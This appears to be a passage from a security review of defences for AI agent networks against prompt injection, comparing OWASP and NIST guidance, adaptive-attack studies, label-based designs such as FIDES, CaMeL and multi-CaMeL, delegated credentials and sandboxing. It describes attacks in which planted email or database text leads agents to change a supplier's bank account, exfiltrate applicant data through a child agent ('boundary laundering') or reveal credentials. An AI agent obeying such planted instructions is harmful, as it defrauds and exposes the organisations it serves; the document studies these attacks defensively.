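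OWASP's work on agents ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage. This seems to contradict the study's statement that no framework covers most of any category. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the mean score divided by three. A framework that covered nothing would then score 33%, and a score of 65.3% would mean an average of 1.96, which is only 48% of the way from no coverage to full coverage.

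The researchers got most of their list of threats by prompting a generative AI model with descriptions of agent systems, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then did a first review of their plausibility and accuracy. That is a long list for one reviewer, and some of the threats that remained seem remote, such as agents that influence how a server distributes its workload. A framework that omits such threats gets a lower score but may be no less useful as a guide.

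The choice of threats also affects the comparison of frameworks. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others had already documented. This requirement helps reveal gaps, but it makes any NIST document in the comparison likely to score badly. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the study in response to a NIST request for information, and it is more useful as a list of questions for NIST than as a ranking of frameworks.

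### Current OWASP and NIST guidance

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) presented a list of ten main risks for agents, with separate entries for poisoned memory and context, insecure messages between agents, and failures that cascade from one agent to others. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds that the memory entry includes poisoned retrieval stores and embeddings. All of these can change after a review. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* interprets the list as a sign that no single control or checkpoint is enough.

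OWASP's June 2026 guidance distinguishes periodic from continuous checks. It rates an organisation's control over its agents from level 0 to level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). At level 2, the organisation has formal policies and requires human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitors agents only periodically. At level 3, it tracks unusual behaviour in real time, enforces policies through software and can halt an agent. An organisation whose controls are too weak for its agents should either improve the controls or reduce the agents' permissions. Reducing permissions also lets a single review certify more of what the agents cannot do.

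In September, OWASP (2026) released a new list of risks for language-model applications and took over the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The standard defines points in an agent platform where a company can apply its own policies at runtime, which would let the company use the same policy across several frameworks. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, urged security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to place enforceable controls on what it can access and do. The announcement includes no evidence of how well the standard stops attacks.

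NIST's guidance for agent networks is less complete. The agency is developing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposals, and the only outline available was for predictive AI. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term.

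A draft of 9 November by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provides a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations, organised partly by the stage of a system's life at which an attack occurs. Future standards could build on it, but NIST has published more direct advice on agents' permissions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes principles that NIST staff and a co-author at the research organisation MITRE published on 27 October. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and a tamper-evident log should record its actions.

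These principles fit the division between certified limits and continuous checks. A reviewer can certify the access rules. When a permission expires, the system must decide again whether the agent still needs it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends monitoring for unexpected activity, validating the monitors, and verifying containment again before agents resume work. It also calls for a risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes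 Off-Script* (2026). The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

However, the document defines a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. National Law Review explains that an action resulting from prompt injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The recommended monitoring could still detect an injected agent, but a company that recorded only incidents that met this definition would leave out the supplier fraud, because the agents would have been following an attacker's instructions.

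## Tests of defences that limit what a deceived agent can do

To prevent the supplier fraud, a company can try to keep attackers from deceiving its agents, or it can limit what a deceived agent can do. Filters, warnings in the prompt and extra training aim to prevent the deception. They often perform well against a fixed list of attacks but much worse against an attacker who studies the defence and adjusts.

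### Filters and instructions against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks tailored to each one. Some of the defences protect a model against planted instructions, and others against users seeking forbidden answers. The attacks came from programs that revised each attempt after seeing the result, and from more than 500 people in an online competition.

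The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two prompt-based defences let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The study shows that a low success rate against fixed attacks is poor evidence of security. It does not rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, or show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because they gave their attackers ample computing power.

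Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks against each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the success rate averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

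*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups that had secrets to protect. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that succeeded was ordinary program code that checked the model's replies, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That result may not apply to the supplier fraud, because a program can search a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can judge whether a new bank account is genuine.

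### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control also uses a check outside the model, here applied to an agent's actions. A program labels each piece of data by its origin, copies the label to everything derived from that data, and checks each tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version built at Microsoft.

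A FIDES label has two parts. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its readers are the people on both lists:

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

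In the supplier example, the employee's request is trusted and the stranger's email is not. Once a model has read both, nobody can reliably tell which one shaped its next output, so the program gives the output the combined label of the whole context, which is untrusted. The policy permits a consequential action, such as changing an account, only if the request for it is trusted, so the program refuses the account change however persuasive the email was. The policy also permits an outgoing message only if every recipient may read the data in it.

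Applied this simply, the method would make most agents nearly unusable, because after reading one untrusted email they could take no further consequential actions. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context by storing the email under a variable name and showing the model only the name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the email and store the answer in another variable. If the plan depends on the email's content, the program can restrict the second model to answering yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, although an attacker may still change it from no to yes.

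CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies the tool calls. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against a policy. An email can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch.

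### What the labels cost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat service. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The benchmark's scorer had counted three successful attacks with the policies on, but the researchers reclassified them after reading the records.

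Without any attack, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four settings, and FIDES with its policies completed 50%. The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent also runs under the policies, which reduce it to 42%. The policies were meant to block many of the lost tasks. In the banking tasks, for example, the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

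The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks uses, but a company has no list of the fields that attacks will use in its own data. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so missing labels are also a risk.

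CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less. The same paper reports that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but used nearly three times as many tokens. Those figures come from o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, so they do not show that CaMeL is the better design.

### Labels across child agents

An agent network needs labels that persist when information passes from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a network in which the labels did not persist. They gave CaMeL to each of three agents: a parent, a child that queried a database of job applicants, and a child that sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

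The parent and the database child followed their original plans. But the parent's program inserted the summary into the task it wrote for the messaging child. That child treated its task as a trusted request from its user, so it planned an extra email and sent the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that protecting each agent separately cannot protect a network that reads untrusted data if parents can freely use tool results in the tasks they write.

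Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to a child into a message and a set of variables. The child's planning model reads only the message, and the software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

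The middle figure amounts to about nine successes in 4,745 runs, all through boundary laundering. It probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was only about 14 points.

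These tests ran without any policy on the values that tools may accept, so they measure whether an attacker can add a step to the plan. In the supplier example, the plan may already include copying new bank details from an email into the supplier's record. If the email contains an attacker's account number, multi-CaMeL would pass it to the payments child as data, and the child would enter it. Preventing this requires a policy on where account numbers may come from, which multi-CaMeL can enforce because it preserves the labels.

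Other designs give child agents more freedom. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a child agent that will handle untrusted data can still use tools, and labels restrict its calls only after it has read some of that data. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists more systems that carry labels across tasks, web pages and messages between agents.

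### Labels in stored memory

Multi-CaMeL covers trees of agents in which each child starts afresh, and its designers leave shared memory to future work. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) addresses memory in a single agent. In its example, which closely resembles the supplier email, an agent saves the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed.

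SPA stores the label with the saved item. When a later request needs the item, the planning model receives only a description of it, and the original label returns with the content when the plan runs. The attack success rate was 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several requests in sequence. The label checks were costly. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without them and 29.0% with them, and on the multi-request version the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

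The memory itself kept working. When an earlier result was available, later requests retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks, compared with 95.4% without them. The losses came mainly from plans that used outside data in an important action. A plan to pay an invoice does this, so a strict policy can block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

Untrusted or confidential labels also accumulate as agents exchange text, which researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without language models. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, and the researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls per task, that share was about five percentage points above the ideal when all messages passed through a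 central agent, about three points above it when the agents formed a ring, and equal to it when every agent could message every other.

Direct links help because fewer agents have to relay labelled text. They also create more connections to monitor, with 190 among 20 fully connected agents compared with 20 if each agent communicates only with a central one. Keeping sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a safe way to relax labels. Their measure counts calls that a policy might block rather than failed tasks, so it can be used to compare layouts but not to estimate how much work a company would lose.

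### Credentials that can only shrink

An agent's credentials can also limit the damage. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a parent can pass on part of its authority to a child but can never add to it. Each grant of authority lists a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. It also has a depth, which limits further delegation. The system creates a child's grant, c, from the parent's grant, p, only if all of these conditions hold:

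- purpose(c) ⪯ purpose(p), meaning that the child's purpose is the same or narrower;
- labels(c) ⊆ labels(p), where the labels are the kinds of data;
- operations(c) ⊆ operations(p);
- destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p);
- depth(c) < depth(p).

An agent with depth 0 cannot delegate, so a parent with depth 2 can have children and grandchildren but no further descendants. Suppose the supplier system's parent may search emails, save notes and change accounts, but it allows its child, the reader, only to search emails and save notes. Then neither the reader nor any agent it spawns can change an account, whatever the email contains.

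The capability registry that Cai and colleagues proposed follows the same principle, and *AgentCap* (2026) adds a way to verify it. Each parent signs the grant it passes on. Before accepting a child's grant, the system checks every signature back to the original one and checks that no grant in the chain has been revoked. It never relies on the result of an earlier check, so revoking the parent's grant stops a running child at its next check. The proposed revocation log would do much the same for text.

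Shrinking credentials restrict what a child can obtain from the system but not what it can learn from its parent, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which applies such limits to data shared between organisations, points out. Like the registry, these credentials would therefore let the payments child carry out a false task from its parent.

Progent checks each tool call of a single agent against rules on tools and arguments. Tests of it give some idea of how restricting permissions affects security and task completion. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports a small trial with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three of AgentDojo's four settings. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

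### Network limits and sandboxes

Rules on tool calls have a gap when one of the tools is a command line, because a permitted command can start another program that the rules never examine. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends that companies enforce limits in the operating system, which apply to every program the agent starts. The company's red team, a group that attacks systems in order to test them, considers three limits mandatory:

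- no network connections except to approved addresses;
- no writing to files outside the agent's workspace;
- no writing to the files that configure agents, wherever they are.

The limit on configuration files would have hindered AgentWorm, which needed its victims to rewrite their own standing instructions. NVIDIA advises that not even a user's approval should override this limit. For other exceptions, it advises that the user approve each instance separately, because one approval that covers many later actions is not adequate protection.

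NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of testing by its red team. The agents the team exploited usually had the same failures: too many people could use the agent, the agent could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its network connections, and it could read passwords or access keys in plain text. Where network limits were in force, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

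The limits did not stop every leak. The testers could often get an agent to reveal credentials in the chat, which no network rule covered. NVIDIA concludes that secrets should stay out of the agent's environment. The post gives no success rates or number of agents tested, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own product, but the advice follows from how the leaks occurred. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar gap. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL's labels can block that message because they record where the data came from.

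OpenAI's Codex already has both kinds of limit on by default.

### The supplier email with defences in place

The false bank details could reach an agent in a retrieved passage, in the reader child's summary, or in a note that a later agent retrieves. The table shows how each defence would affect these three routes. Its entries are based on the defences' designs because nobody has tested this example in an experiment.

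| Defence | Retrieved passage | Summary | Saved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking credentials | The reader cannot change accounts | Open | Open, unless the reader loses the right to save notes |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | The email cannot alter the reader's plan | Open | Open if the store drops the label |
| Labels across agents and memory, with a policy on account numbers | Account change blocked | Account change blocked, summary still false | Account change blocked, note still false |
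| A person confirms each new account | Account change blocked if the person checks properly | The same, but the summary is still false | The same, but the note is still false |
| Network limits and sandbox | Blocks data sent to unapproved addresses | Open | Open |

Network limits do little to stop an agent from changing an account, because the change is internal and needs no connection to the attacker. Permission checks at retrieval and anomaly detection would not reliably stop the email either.

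A limit on the child agent that makes payments stops it from sending the money, but the reader agent's report still contains the false account number, and an employee who trusts the report might enter the number by hand. CaMeL explicitly excludes from its scope this kind of harm, in which planted text leads only to misleading text. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance also excludes it and treats it as the user's responsibility.

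Genuine suppliers also change banks and often announce it by email, so a policy that rejects every account number from an email needs an exception. A safe exception would require an employee to call the supplier on a number the company already had, so that the confirmation comes from a source the attacker does not control. Asking the employee to click "approve" is weaker. NVIDIA warns that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them.

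### Strict limits or better models

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states one side of the debate in its title. On this view, a model resists an attack only with some probability, and an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation* quotes figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that support this view. In a test of coding agents with adaptive attackers, the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

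If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate after a hundred attempts would have been 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%. The measured rate was lower, which suggests that some targets resisted consistently and that the model's training did more than lower the odds of each attempt. An attacker who kept trying could still succeed against most targets.

Results from newer models strengthen the case for training. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, unprotected agents obeyed 36.1% of attacks with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 with GPT-5.5. A company that uses GPT-5.5 might reasonably question giving up a seventh of its tasks for a defence when none of the tested attacks succeeded without it. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating the GPT-5.5 result as evidence of general robustness.

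*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models against attackers that adapt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% when the attacker could use its full budget. An outsider who emails a company's agent seldom sees how it responds, so they could not easily make 150 informed attempts. But they could practise on the same commercial model before sending anything.

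*Adaptive Evaluation* notes that researchers have tested strict limits on agents mostly against fixed attacks, the same method that made the 12 broken defences look strong. The paper tested Progent against one adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. This result is mildly encouraging, but the attack's wording may also have made the small model less likely to obey it. The company behind the paper also builds its security tools on such limits.

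A fixed policy is harder for an attacker to defeat than a filter. To change an account, the attacker must find an error in the policy, the labels or the code, or achieve the goal through actions the policy permits. The smaller losses with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also suggest that strict limits are less of a drawback with better models, so a company can use both. It can rely on the model's training for work that is easy to correct, such as a draft summary, and apply a strict rule, despite the lost convenience, where a single mistake would send money to a stranger.
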